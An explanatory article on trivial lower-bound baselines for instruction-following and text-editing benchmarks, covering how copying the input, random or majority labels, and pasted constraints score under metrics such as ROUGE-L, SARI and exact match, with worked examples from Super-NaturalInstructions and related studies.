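# Trivial baselines for instruction-following benchmarks: copying the input, random labels and prompts without instructions

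## What instruction-following benchmarks score, and why they need a lower bound

An instruction-following benchmark tests whether a language model can carry out a task from a written description. For each task, the model receives a plain-language description and an input. Its score is the average, over many tasks, of how well its answers match reference answers. A procedure that ignores the descriptions can earn part of that score, and on some tasks a large part, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model followed the descriptions.

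Two tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) show how this happens. In one, a textual entailment task, the model gets two sentences and must answer "1" if the second follows from the first and "0" if not. In one example, the first sentence mentions that Aristide "killed a conference" called by Prime Minister Robert Malval, and the second states that Aristide had Malval murdered. The right answer is "0". A model that gives this answer may have distinguished killing a conference from killing a person, or it may have guessed. Wang and colleagues balanced the labels of their test tasks, so random guessing between "0" and "1" is right about half the time.

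The other task is to turn a disfluent question into a fluent one. The input begins with a false start, "What kind of, no hold up," and continues with the intended question, "what describes the proportionality of acceleration to force and mass?" The reference answer is the intended question alone. A program that copies the whole input corrects nothing, but its output contains every word of the reference in the right order, so a score that counts shared words will reward it.

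### The design of Super-NaturalInstructions

The benchmark holds 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, the work of 88 contributors. Each task comes with a *task definition*, a plain-language description of how to turn an input into an output, which runs to 56.6 words on average. It also comes with *demonstrations*, worked pairs of input and output. The dataset includes wrong answers and explanations as well, but Wang and colleagues found that the wrong answers helped little and the explanations hurt, so their standard prompt consists of the definition and two correct demonstrations. The *task instruction* is everything that tells the model what to do, whether definition, demonstrations or both. In the paper's notation, a model $M$ should produce the output $y$ from the instruction $I_t$ of task $t$ and an input $x$:

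$$M(I_t, x) = y$$

A *trivial baseline* is a procedure that reaches some of the same outputs without doing the task that $I_t$ describes.

What such a procedure can do depends on the kind of answer a task requires. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the benchmark and sorts its tasks by whether the set of possible outputs is fixed. In a *classification task* the answer comes from a fixed *label space*, such as "0" and "1", while in a *generation task* it is free text, such as a rewritten question or a title. Label spaces vary greatly in size. One test task has 47 domains to choose from, so a blind guess is right about 2% of the time.

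The test tasks are *unseen*, meaning the model has not trained on them. Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks in 12 categories, 119 in English and 35 in other languages. They also removed any training task that shares a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English track. Each test task contributes at most 100 instances, for 15,310 in total, so a task with thousands of examples cannot dominate the average.

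With this split they measured the effect of *instruction tuning*, which means training a language model further on many tasks and their instructions so that it can do new tasks from instructions alone. Their model, Tk-Instruct, is an instruction-tuned version of T5, an older Google language model. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 62.0 on the English test tasks. A T5 of the same size without instruction tuning scored 30.2, and OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT scored 52.1. Wang and colleagues concluded from results like these that instruction tuning does teach models to follow instructions.

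That conclusion may well be right, but it assumes the converse of the project's premise. The Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the benchmark states that a model that understands instructions should solve any unseen task, given its instructions. This implies that understanding produces a high score, but not that a high score, still less a middling one, comes from understanding. To infer understanding from a score, one has to know how high a model can score without it.

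By 2026 the benchmark was no longer a hard test. *SkillSmith* (2026), a study of how to combine skills that a model has already learned, describes the benchmark's tasks as "arguably trivial" for current base models and gives this as one reason why the best fine-tuning methods scored about the same on it. Researchers still use it in other roles. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compares tuning methods on a sequence of 15 of its tasks, and *SUPERNOVA* (2026) turns some of its tasks into questions with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. The benchmark is still useful for studying trivial baselines because its tasks are simple, its instructions have separable parts, and a single number summarizes performance across the tasks.

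### Exact match and ROUGE-L

The strictest way to score an answer is *exact match*, the share of outputs identical to a reference answer, usually after some tidying of the text. According to AllenNLP's *squad* documentation, the evaluation script for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, lowercases both texts and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces before comparing them. When a task has several acceptable answers, Hugging Face's code for the same metric keeps the best result. In one word-analogy item from Super-NaturalInstructions, the answer is a tool that goes with washing, and any of "soap", "washcloth", "detergent" or "rag" earns the full point.

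Exact match suits labels and fails on free text, where two good titles for the same article may have hardly a word in common. Wang and colleagues therefore reported ROUGE-L, a softer score that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed for judging automatic summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and an answer $Y$ of $n$ words, recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the answer recovers, and precision $P$ is the share of the answer that belongs to the match:

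$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

ROUGE-L is the value $F$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of recall relative to precision. Current implementations, such as the one in the evaluation metrics library MMEval, weight them equally, which reduces the formula to $F = 2PR/(P+R)$. Benchmarks commonly multiply the result by 100.

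Copying the disfluent question gives a 16-word answer that contains all 10 words of the reference in order. The LCS is therefore 10, recall is 10/10, precision is 10/16 and $F$ is 0.77. Exact match scores the same answer zero. The summarization contests for which Lin built the metric set the weight $\beta$ so high that only recall counted, and under that setting the copied question would score 1.

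ROUGE-L gives some weight to word order, but too little to capture meaning reliably. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The answer "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom, still scores 0.5.

Some earlier studies scored classification tasks by listing the permitted answers and checking which one the model assigned the highest probability. Wang and colleagues instead had the model generate free text on every task because, they argued, a model given a new task in practice has no list of options to rank. They therefore needed a metric that works on any string, and they used ROUGE-L for labels and free text alike. When the reference is a one-word label and the model writes one word, ROUGE-L and exact match give the same score, either 1 or 0. The two can differ when the output is longer. If the reference is "1"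 and the model writes "The answer is 1", exact match gives 0 and ROUGE-L gives 0.4. ROUGE-L can also give partial credit for a wrong answer. If the labels are "Text one" and "Text two", as in a task that Yin and colleagues annotated, the wrong label scores 0.5 because both labels contain "Text".

Wang and colleagues checked that these quirks did not distort the overall results. Across categories that researchers usually treat as classification, ROUGE-L and accuracy had a correlation of 0.970. ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings, which recorded how often a crowdworker found the model's answer at least as good as the reference, was 0.998. That second correlation covers only five systems, with scores ranging from 14 to 62 points. Wang's dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), gives the values behind it. Copying the input scored 15.2 with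 the raters and 14.2 on ROUGE-L, so on average the metric does not overrate copying. But InstructGPT and a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, the two systems closest together, rank in opposite orders on the two measures (64.6 against 64.1 from the raters, 52.1 against 54.3 on ROUGE-L). ROUGE-L can separate a strong system from a weak one, but it is less informative about a gap of two points, and less still about single tasks. Both the original paper and the dissertation acknowledge that a copied input can score high on rewriting and error correction.

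Newer benchmarks have mostly moved away from word overlap, but their scores still don't fully measure whether a reply does the task. IFEval, with 541 prompts, and its successor IFBench add constraints to a request, largely on wording and format, and a program checks whether the reply meets them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither score covers the main task. A reply can therefore meet every constraint without fulfilling the request. The paper's own benchmark adds constraints on what each section of a document must say, with a language model as judge. Such judges are now common. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade three instruction-following benchmarks. Language-model judges also make errors, and the one chosen for *LIFT* reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations, where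 1 would be full agreement.

### Two families of baseline

Researchers have built trivial baselines in two ways, and the results answer different questions.

One way to set a lower bound is to use no model. The *copy baseline* returns the input unchanged, and the *random-label baseline* draws an answer at random from the label space. Yin and colleagues use the copy baseline on generation tasks and the random-label baseline on classification tasks, then average over all tasks. The average shows how many points a procedure that understands nothing can score on these tasks with this metric. It takes almost no computation and is the same for every model under test.

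The other way is to keep the model and remove or alter part of its prompt. Yin and colleagues remove the definition and keep the two demonstrations (the *no-definition baseline*). In other variants, they shuffle the words of the definition or replace it with a few fields, such as the task's category and label list. They retrain each model on the altered prompts before testing it. This measures how much a model's score depends on the removed or altered part, so each model needs its own run. On the tasks that Yin and colleagues held out for development, the no-definition baseline ranged from 38.63 for the smallest model to 44.26 for the largest, while the model-free procedure had a single score of 39.22.

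Neither kind of baseline can replace the other. A model may beat copying and guessing by a wide margin by imitating the demonstrations well, without ever using the definition. A model may also lose several points without the definition, which shows that it was using it, and still score no better than random guessing when the definition is included.

### What "lower bound" means

Yin and colleagues describe their model-free procedures as lower bounds on model performance. The term is best understood in an older, looser sense from language research. In mathematics, a lower bound is a value that nothing in the set can fall below, and the only such bound here is zero, which any model can reach by writing nonsense.

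Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, asked whether 70% was a good result for a program that decides which sense an ambiguous word has in a text. They compared their system with what they called a straw man, which ignores the context and always picks the word's most frequent sense. On "interest" the straw man got 60% and the system got 72%. On "sentence" the straw man got 62% and the system got 98%, but on "issue" the straw man got 96% and the system got only 94%. Relative to this baseline, 94% on "issue" was a worse result than 72% on "interest", and you can't see this from the system's scores alone. Gale and colleagues expected reasonable systems to beat this lower bound in general but acknowledged that not all of them do. They attributed the result on "issue" to their system ignoring how common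 each sense was, which is a handicap when one sense accounts for nearly every case.

The same thing happens with instructions. Yin and colleagues trained BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, with full task definitions and two demonstrations. It scored 48.92 on classification tasks, below the 53.36 for random labels. One likely cause is that the model writes free text, which may not match any permitted label, while the random baseline always outputs a permitted one. On generation tasks the model scored 33.79, against 28.94 for copying the input, and its overall average was 40.17, against 39.22 for the baselines. Larger and later models can also do poorly against a random baseline. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) removed the content of the options from multiple-choice questions, leaving the labels and an instruction. Instruction-tuned models came near the random baseline only when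 the labels were numerals, and their scores dropped sharply with other labels that meant the same.

The lower bound is a reference level that researchers have to choose. Gale and colleagues admitted to letting their baseline "cheat" by looking up the most frequent sense in the test data, which makes the bound harder to beat. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) similarly uses the correct answers to find the best constant answer for each test set, then reports the difference between a model's accuracy and that answer's accuracy. On one of its tasks, repeating a single label is right 82.3% of the time. The choice of bound can change how good a model looks. On the English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues got 14.2 by copying the input and 28.5 by copying the output of a random demonstration. T0, an instruction-tuned model whose training prompts had a different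 style, scored 32.3, which is 18.1 points above the first baseline and 3.8 above the second.

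## Copying the input as the answer

The copy baseline returns the input unchanged. Suppose the task is to correct grammar, the input is "She go to school yesterday" and the reference is "She went to school yesterday". Each sentence has five words, and four of them match in order, so copying gets a ROUGE-L of 0.8. Exact match is 0, and so is a score that counts only changes, because the copy doesn't replace "go" with "went".

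The 0.8 has little to do with grammar. For the same item, the answer "She goes to school yesterday" also gets 0.8, though it is still wrong. "She attended school yesterday" is correct but gets only 0.67, because it differs from the reference in more places. A model that corrects the sentence can therefore score lower than a program that copies it.

Copying also scores higher on longer sentences with the same number of errors. If the correction replaces $k$ of a sentence's $m$ words one for one, the copy's ROUGE-L is normally $1 - k/m$. With one wrong word in 20, copying scores 0.95, so a model that corrects the mistake can gain only 0.05. Copying scores 0.63 even on a sentence from the grammar-correction task of Super-NaturalInstructions that contains "preson", "somethnig", "thay" and "coluld", among other errors.

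### Why the average is only 14.2

Wang and colleagues got an average ROUGE-L of only 14.2 by copying the input on the English test tasks, mainly because most of these tasks don't ask for a revised version of the input. In six of the 12 test categories, which hold most of the English tasks, the answer is usually a label or a word or two. For example, a pair of sentences about Aristide doesn't contain the label "0", so copying it scores zero. When a long input happens to contain the right word, the rest of the copied text brings precision close to zero.

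Length has the same effect on titles. In one title-generation item, the article has 114 words and the reference title, "Hillary Clinton calls for gun control after Las Vegas shooting", has 10. A copy of the article contains 5 of the title's words in the right order, but those are only 5 of its 114 words, so ROUGE-L is 0.08.

Copying scores well when the answer is a light revision of the input, as in question rewriting and grammar correction. The test set has 11 question-rewriting tasks and one grammar-correction task, which together make up about a tenth of the English tasks. Even if copying scored 80 on all 12, they would add only 8 points to the average. The remaining points come from tasks where the input and answer partly overlap, such as turning a table of restaurant data into a sentence. Returning the string "name[The Mill], eatType[restaurant], area[riverside], near[The Rice Boat]"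 scores 44 on that task, although it isn't a sentence. Copying scores 5.4 on the 35 non-English tasks because nearly all of them are classification.

An average of 14.2 therefore tells you little about any one task. On rewriting and error correction, a copy can be hard to beat.

### Scoring the changes instead of the text

Researchers who work on text editing met this problem early and built scores that look at the input as well as the answer and the reference. The most common is SARI, which came out of research on text simplification. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RewriteLM*, define it as the mean of three F1 scores:

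$$\mathrm{SARI} = \frac{F_{\text{add}} + F_{\text{keep}} + F_{\text{delete}}}{3}$$

$F_{\text{add}}$ measures how well the answer matches the reference in the word sequences added to the input, $F_{\text{keep}}$ in those kept and $F_{\text{delete}}$ in those removed. Programs usually compute each part for sequences of one, two, three and four words and take the average.

A copy adds and deletes nothing, so it can score only on the keep part. That part is at most 1, so SARI is at most 1/3. In the school example, the copy keeps five words and the reference keeps four of them. For single words, keep precision is 4/5, keep recall is 1, $F_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.89 and SARI is 0.30. Longer sequences lower the score because every sequence that includes "go" is wrong. Averaged over all four lengths, $F_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.51 and SARI is 0.17.

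The limit of one third depends on how the program handles 0/0. Delete precision is the number of correct deletions divided by the number of deletions, which is 0/0 for a copy. If the program assigns 0 to this, the limit holds. If it assigns 1 and scores deletions by precision alone, the copy gets a deletion score of 1 and a SARI of about 0.50 in the example. The choice also affects good answers. "She went to school yesterday" contains no four-word sequence from the input, so the keep score at that length is also 0/0, and a perfect correction gets 0.92 under the first rule and 1 under the second. When a sentence needs no correction, the copy is the right answer, but it still gets only a third under the first rule.

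Published tables give some indication of how programs handled 0/0. Knappich, Razniewski and Friedrich (2023), in *BoschAI @ PLABA 2023*, report that the reference answers themselves scored 98.1 on ROUGE-L but only 81.5 on SARI. Counting 0/0 as 0 would easily explain the gap. But one copy score that Shu and colleagues reproduce is 33.6, slightly more than a third of the maximum, so the program apparently gave credit on some items for additions or deletions that were never made. SARI scores from different papers are comparable only if the code handles such cases the same way.

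A stricter score drops the keep part. *Text Editing by Command* (Faltings, Galley and colleagues, 2020) lists the edits that turn the input into the answer, each as an operation, a position and a word, and compares them with the edits in the reference. In the school example, the reference has two edits, deleting "go" and inserting "went". The copy has no edits, so it scores 0.

| Answer to "She go to school yesterday" | ROUGE-L | SARI (0/0 = 0) | Word-edit F1 |
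|---|---|---|---|
| She go to school yesterday (copy) | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0 |
| She goes to school yesterday | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| She attended school yesterday | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| She went to school yesterday (reference) | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

Both edit scores correctly rank the copy last. But they also rank the incorrect "goes" above the correct "attended", because the answer with "attended" also makes a deletion that the single reference doesn't. Edit scores remove the advantage of copying, but they still penalize a good answer that differs from the reference.

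### Copy rows in text-editing research

Studies of text editing have reported the copy baseline for years, often in the top row of the results table. The systems in these tables are now old, but the scoring still works the same way.

Faltings and colleagues trained their editing model on about a million single-sentence changes from Wikipedia's revision history, using the human editors' comments as commands. The median sentence had 23 words and the median edit touched three of them, so an unedited sentence was already close to its target. Their "parrot" baseline, which returned the sentence unchanged, scored 0.67 on BLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation, and the full model scored 0.70. Three reduced versions, one without the command, one without supporting text from a search engine and one with only the sentence, scored below the parrot, between 0.62 and 0.65. The differences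 were much larger on word edits, where the parrot scored 0, the reduced versions 0.23 to 0.28 and the full model 0.41. The full model also reproduced 30% of the reference sentences exactly.

In *CoEDIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tuned models on 82,000 editing examples and compared them with general-purpose models on grammar, simplification, coherence and style. Copying the input averaged 27.6 over the benchmarks, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct (27.3) and GPT-3 without examples (27.4). Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, averaged slightly higher at 28.4, while the 3-billion-parameter CoEDIT model averaged 51.4. An instruction-tuned model's score is not evidence that it can edit if copying scores about the same.

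The copy baseline can also help explain what a weak model is doing. Alpaca was within two points of copying on all 11 datasets that Raheja and colleagues scored with SARI, which suggests that it mostly returned the input. They also observed that GPT-3 and LLaMA often repeated the input on harder tasks or wrote an unrelated continuation. Alpaca's outputs can't have been clean copies, though, because it scored 6.4 on JFLEG, the collection behind the grammar task in Super-NaturalInstructions, by GLEU, a variant of BLEU for grammar correction, while a clean copy scored 40.5. Tk-Instruct scored higher than copying on JFLEG by SARI (35.2 to 26.7) but lower by GLEU (26.8 to 40.5).

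The same split appears in the EditEval results that *G-SPEED* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces next to its own. EditEval is a benchmark of text-improvement tasks. By average SARI, copying came last with 27.8, and the models ranged from 29.7 to 43.2. By GLEU, copying came first on all three subsets of ITERATER, a collection of human revisions. It scored 86.0 on fluency, against 85.2 for the best model, 62.9 against 58.4 on clarity, and 77.2 against 70.4 on coherence, where ChatGPT got 33.5. The human revisers had changed little, so a model that rewrote freely lost points even if its version read better.

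SARI can also favour copying when the task is mainly to add text. Two of the EditEval datasets that Shu and colleagues used require new information from outside documents. On one of them, WFI, copying scored 33.6, as noted above, and nine of the 11 models scored lower, including both of Shu and colleagues' own. When the reference keeps nearly all of the input, a copy gets nearly full marks on the part of SARI that measures kept text, and a model that rephrases the input while adding to it loses some of those marks. Shu and colleagues therefore also reported Update-ROUGE, which computes ROUGE-L only on the sentences that changed. On the other dataset, FRUIT, copying scored 29.8 on SARI and 0 on Update-ROUGE. On WFI, the better of Shu and colleagues' two models scored 49.5 on Update-ROUGE, and the model with the highest SARI score got 20.4.

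The clearest case comes from Knappich and colleagues, who simplified abstracts of biomedical papers for lay readers. Copying the original sentence got the best BLEU (27.0) and tied for the best ROUGE-L (53.9), but it got the lowest SARI (15.6). Even an empty output got a higher SARI (21.7), because it deletes the difficult words. Their system with the best SARI (43.9) got only 22.3 on BLEU. They suggest that good simplifications come in many forms while the unedited words are always the same, so almost any edit, even a good one, lowers the overlap.

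Knappich and colleagues also link copying to the way models are trained. More than half of the words in a reference simplification already appear in the original, so most of the training signal in ordinary fine-tuning favours copying the next word. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they trained this way changed 33 characters per sentence on average, while the human annotators changed 90. When they gave edited words more weight in training, the model changed 60 characters and its SARI rose from 39.0 to 42.5. Its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores fell, so a team choosing its model by either metric would have rejected the improvement.

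### Comparing the remedies

Edit-based scores are the most direct remedy because they remove most or all of the credit for copying the input and need no change to the model. However, they measure agreement with one writer's edits, which need not match quality. In the shared task that Knappich and colleagues entered, their system had the highest SARI (44.65), and human raters gave it 88.86 for simplicity. A baseline system had the lowest SARI (35.97), but raters gave it 93.53 for simplicity and rated the two systems equally for accuracy.

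A high edit score doesn't show that the model used the instruction. Raheja and colleagues trained one version of their model with instructions randomly swapped between tasks. On a dataset for removing biased wording, that version had a SARI score of 69.2, against 70.4 for the version trained with correct instructions. Exact match fell much further, from 48.8 to 25.4. The model had learned to make roughly the right kind of edit without reliably linking it to the instruction.

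Another remedy is to forbid copying. Faltings and colleagues had their model produce five candidate sentences and discarded any that was identical to the source. This suited their data because every item was a real edit. In grammar correction, some sentences are already correct, and the ban would force an error. A model can also get around the ban by changing a comma. Measuring how much the model changed gives more information than a ban. Shu and colleagues report the edit ratio, the number of word edits divided by the length of the source. In their benchmark of longer rewrites, the average ratio was 0.71 for the human references, 0.13 for ChatGPT and 0.29 for their own best model. The ratio needs a second measure because a model can also raise it by inventing content. PaLM 2, a Google model, reached 1.22 before any instruction tuning, with low scores for faithfulness to the source.

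The simplest remedy is to report the copy score for every task. Wang and colleagues did something close to this in an appendix, where they plotted how much a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct gained on each test task over the better of two heuristics, copying the input and copying the answer of a demonstration. On a rewriting task the model then has to beat the copied input, and the low average copy score of 14.2 no longer matters. This doesn't fix ROUGE-L, and a model that makes good but unusual corrections may still score below the copied input. But it shows readers which tasks have this problem, and for those tasks an edit score is worth the extra work.

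### Pasting a constraint into the reply

Current instruction-following benchmarks often ask for a new text that meets a list of constraints. These tasks have no input to copy, but a baseline can copy the constraints instead. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) examined a common way to build such benchmarks, in which a language model reads an existing article and writes constraints that the article meets. This guarantees that the constraints can all be met at once, but it also puts pieces of the article into the prompt.

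One reference article reports on student protests in Alaska and names the organizer. A constraint written from that article alone reads "Identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer of the protest." A model can satisfy it by putting the name in a sentence anywhere in its reply. The constraint includes the name even though the prompt for writing constraints included an instruction to avoid proper nouns. Using a separate prompt to generate general constraints made little difference. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, met 90.4% of those constraints, compared with 89.7% of the original ones.

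Sharma and colleagues changed the source of the constraints instead. They paired each article with a similar one and asked for constraints that both articles meet. The Alaskan organizer became "student government or community groups", and the model being tested had to decide which groups to write about. These shared constraints had the opposite weakness and were often too easy. To find the easy ones, they had a model write each article from the main task alone. This trivial baseline was high, meeting between 53% and 61% of the shared constraints, depending on the type of text, compared with between 19% and 30% of the single-article ones. They then made only the easy constraints harder. On news articles, GPT-5 Mini's rate fell to 78.2%. Two annotators had preferred human-written constraints to the single-article ones by 59% to 36%, but they slightly preferred the revised constraints to the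 human-written ones.

Finally, they changed the scoring. A model shortened each reply to a quarter of its length, and judge models checked whether the summary still met the constraints. They expected pasted phrases to drop out of the summary and constraints that shaped the whole article to survive. This changed the order of the models. On news articles with single-article constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 89.6% of the constraints in the full reply and 15.9% in the summary, while GPT-5 Mini met 79.0% and 30.6%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 met 74.7% and 16.0%, so Sonnet's lead over Haiku disappeared. The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, each tended to give higher scores to models from their own company, but both scored GPT-5 Mini above Sonnet on the summaries.

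Pasting explains only part of the drop, because a summary of about 125 words has no room for all 39 constraints in each prompt. To test the effect of length, Sharma and colleagues asked two models to write 125-word articles directly. On news with single-article constraints, GPT-5 Mini met 78.8% of the constraints in full articles, 37.1% in short articles and 29.3% in summaries, so most of its drop came from length. Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model, met 31.2%, 21.2% and 6.5%, so length explains less than half of its drop. On blogs, the summaries and short articles differed by less than two points for both models, so pasting can explain little of the drop there.

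Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used a model that rates similarity of meaning to measure how closely each constraint resembled the nearest sentence in the reply. For GPT-5 Mini on news, the average fell from 0.589 with single-article constraints to 0.546 with the shared ones, before they made any of the shared constraints harder. The change is in the expected direction but small, and the measure is also affected by style and by how many names a text contains. Llama-3 8B's replies were on average only slightly closer to the constraints than GPT-5 Mini's, even though it did far worse on the summaries. No copy score for constraints is as straightforward as the 14.2 for Super-NaturalInstructions, because if a program pasted all 39 constraints into a reply, a judge would still have to decide how many it had met.

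## Guessing at random from the label list

Random guessing can score well on a classification task, where copying the input scores close to zero. The random-label baseline chooses among the $m$ permitted labels with equal probability on every item, so its expected accuracy is $1/m$, which is 50% for two labels and 33% for three.

This holds even if some labels are more common than others, as Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show in a short proof. Let $\pi_\ell$ be the share of items whose correct answer is label $\ell$. On each of those items the guesser picks $\ell$ with probability $1/m$, so

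$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \pi_\ell \cdot \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \pi_\ell = \frac{1}{m}$$

because the shares add up to 1. If 70% of the answers are "yes" and 30% are "no", the guesser gets half of each group right, which is still 50%.

If items have different numbers of options, the expected accuracy of random guessing is the average of the chances of guessing each item correctly. For example, it is 35% on a test where half the items have two options and the other half have five. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, corrects for guessing on each item. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong one scores $-1$ with two options or $-0.25$ with five, so guessing averages 0 in both cases.

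### When one label is more common

A guesser can benefit from uneven label frequencies only by favoring the common label. If it picks label $\ell$ with probability $q_\ell$ regardless of the input, its expected accuracy is $\sum_\ell \pi_\ell q_\ell$. On the 70/30 task, three ways of choosing $q$ give different accuracies.

| Guesser | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels equally often | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 50% |
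| Each label as often as it occurs | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 58% |
| Always the majority label | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 | 70% |

A guesser that ignores the input can't have a higher expected accuracy than one that always chooses the most common label. Its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the labels' shares of the examples, so it can't exceed the largest share. If all $m$ labels are equally common, every such guesser has an expected accuracy of $1/m$.

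*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), on the automatic labelling of distorted thinking, uses the guesser in the middle row as its baseline. That guesser resembles a model that has learned only how common each label is. The baseline is lenient, because a model that scores 60% on the 70/30 task would beat it and still do worse than a program that always prints "yes".

A method can beat random guessing and still do worse than always guessing the most common answer. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tried to predict people's answers to six questions, on a five-point scale, from photographs of where they eat. The method averaged 40.1%, against 20.5% for random guessing and 34.0% for the most common answer. It beat random guessing on all six questions but fell below the most common answer on two,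 by 3.9 and 9.3 points.

A search for better prompts can push a model towards the majority label. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran an automatic prompt optimizer on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, using questions about ageing and longevity. The model scored 0.203 before the search and 0.540 and 0.545 with two of the configurations it found, and the gain held on a separate set of items. However, the best constant label scored 0.539, so giving the same answer to every question would have achieved nearly all of the gain. On the questions about mortality, the share of "Yes" among the model's readable answers rose from 16.2% before the search to 94.6% and 98.2% afterwards.

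### What the guesser is told

A random-label baseline has the complete list of correctly spelled labels and always answers with exactly one of them. This gives it an advantage over a model, which must read the labels in the task definition or infer them from the demonstrations. Two demonstrations can show at most two of the labels in a three-label task. The model must also write its label in a form that the scoring program accepts. A model can therefore score below chance even when its choices among the labels are better than chance. For example, if it writes a permitted label on three quarters of the items in a two-label task, and 60% of those labels are correct, its accuracy is 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

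The majority baseline also needs the label frequencies. Researchers can take these from training data, as the dietary study did, or from the test answers, as Gale and colleagues did. A model could not learn the test frequencies from its prompt.

The metric can also raise the score for random guessing. Yin and colleagues' random labels averaged 53.36 ROUGE-L on classification tasks. Every such task has at least two labels, so random guessing should average no more than 50 on exact match. The excess most likely comes from the partial credit that ROUGE-L gives to some wrong labels.

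### Copying the answer of a demonstration

Wang and colleagues used a baseline that needs no label list. It picks one of the task's demonstrations at random and returns that demonstration's output as the answer to the new item. On a classification task, the copied output is a permitted label. Wang and colleagues balanced the labels of their test tasks, so any label is right about $1/m$ of the time on a task with $m$ labels. On a generation task, the copied output answers a different input and usually scores low.

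On the English tasks this baseline scored 28.5, twice as much as copying the input. On the 35 non-English tasks, nearly all of them classification, it scored 50.3, about what guessing would score with two labels. OpenAI's GPT-3 led the copied demonstration by 16.5 points on the English tasks but by only 1.0 on the non-English ones, even though its raw score rose from 45.0 to 51.3. InstructGPT's lead shrank from 23.6 points to 2.5, with a score of 52.8 on the non-English tasks. The multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 on those tasks, so they were within reach of models of the time.

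If the labels are unbalanced and the demonstrations are a random sample of the data, copying the label of one demonstration amounts to guessing each label as often as it occurs, which scores 58% on the 70/30 task. Returning the most common label among three demonstrations has an expected score of 61%, and this score approaches 70% as the number of demonstrations grows. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), which tests whether models trained on DNA can pick up a rule from examples, uses the most common output among the demonstrations as its baseline. This is the fairer comparison for a model that sees many demonstrations, since the model could also find the most common label in them.

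### When the answers are not labels

Random guessing has an obvious meaning only when there is a list of answers to choose from. For other tasks, researchers have to devise a procedure, and the score depends on which one they use. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024) specify a procedure for each task in *MERA*, a Russian-language benchmark of 21 tasks. For a quiz, they join two random words from the question. For questions about a text, they take one to three consecutive words from the text. For two of the arithmetic tasks, they pick a random whole number between minus one million and one million, which scored 0.0 on both. Guessing within the range of the real answers would presumably have scored a little higher.

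For one task, rewriting a toxic comment politely, the "random" answer is the unchanged comment, which makes it a copy baseline. It scored 38.2, above all 19 models, the best of which scored 37.9. The score combines politeness, fluency and similarity of meaning, and a copy does well on similarity because its meaning is unchanged.

The random baseline also came first on questions from the Russian school-leaving exam, scoring 6.4 against 2.5 for the best model. It returned a word from the text or one or two numbers from 1 to 4, depending on the kind of answer required, while the models wrote free text. The baseline probably did better because its answers always had the right form. Over the whole benchmark it scored 20.5 and outscored 13 of the 19 models.

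Random guessing also ranked first on a third task, entailment with three labels, partly because of the metric and partly by luck. Fenogenova and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each label. Seven models have an accuracy of 33.3 and a macro-F1 of 16.7. A program that gives every item the same label would get these scores if that label were right for a third of the items, because its F1 would be 50 for that label and 0 for the other two. Guessing at random has the same expected accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 33, which makes it a stronger baseline on this metric. Random guessing scored 36.0 and the best model, Mistral, scored 34.4, but the 36.0 came from a single draw, and the expected value is below Mistral's score.

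When questions have several right answers, the score from random guessing also depends on how the guesser chooses. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, has questions with six options and accepts only the exact set of correct ones. A guesser that picks from all 63 possible sets with equal probability scores 1.6%. One that first picks the size of its set at random and then fills it at random scores 1.74%. One that always picks two options, the most common number of correct answers, scores 2.9%, nearly twice the lowest score.

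*AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical rules, multiplies the chances of guessing each part correctly when an answer has several parts. It counts 1/2 for a yes-or-no field, $1/N$ for a field with $N$ options and 0 for free text and numbers. A guesser therefore has a 1/16 chance on an answer with two yes-or-no fields and one four-option field. Counting 0 for numbers slightly understates a guesser's chance, but it avoids having to choose a range of possible values.

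### How far luck can take a guesser

The figure $1/m$ is an average over many guessers. A single guesser can do better or worse, and how much depends on the number of items. If it answers $n$ items independently, each with probability $p = 1/m$ of being right, its number of correct answers $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

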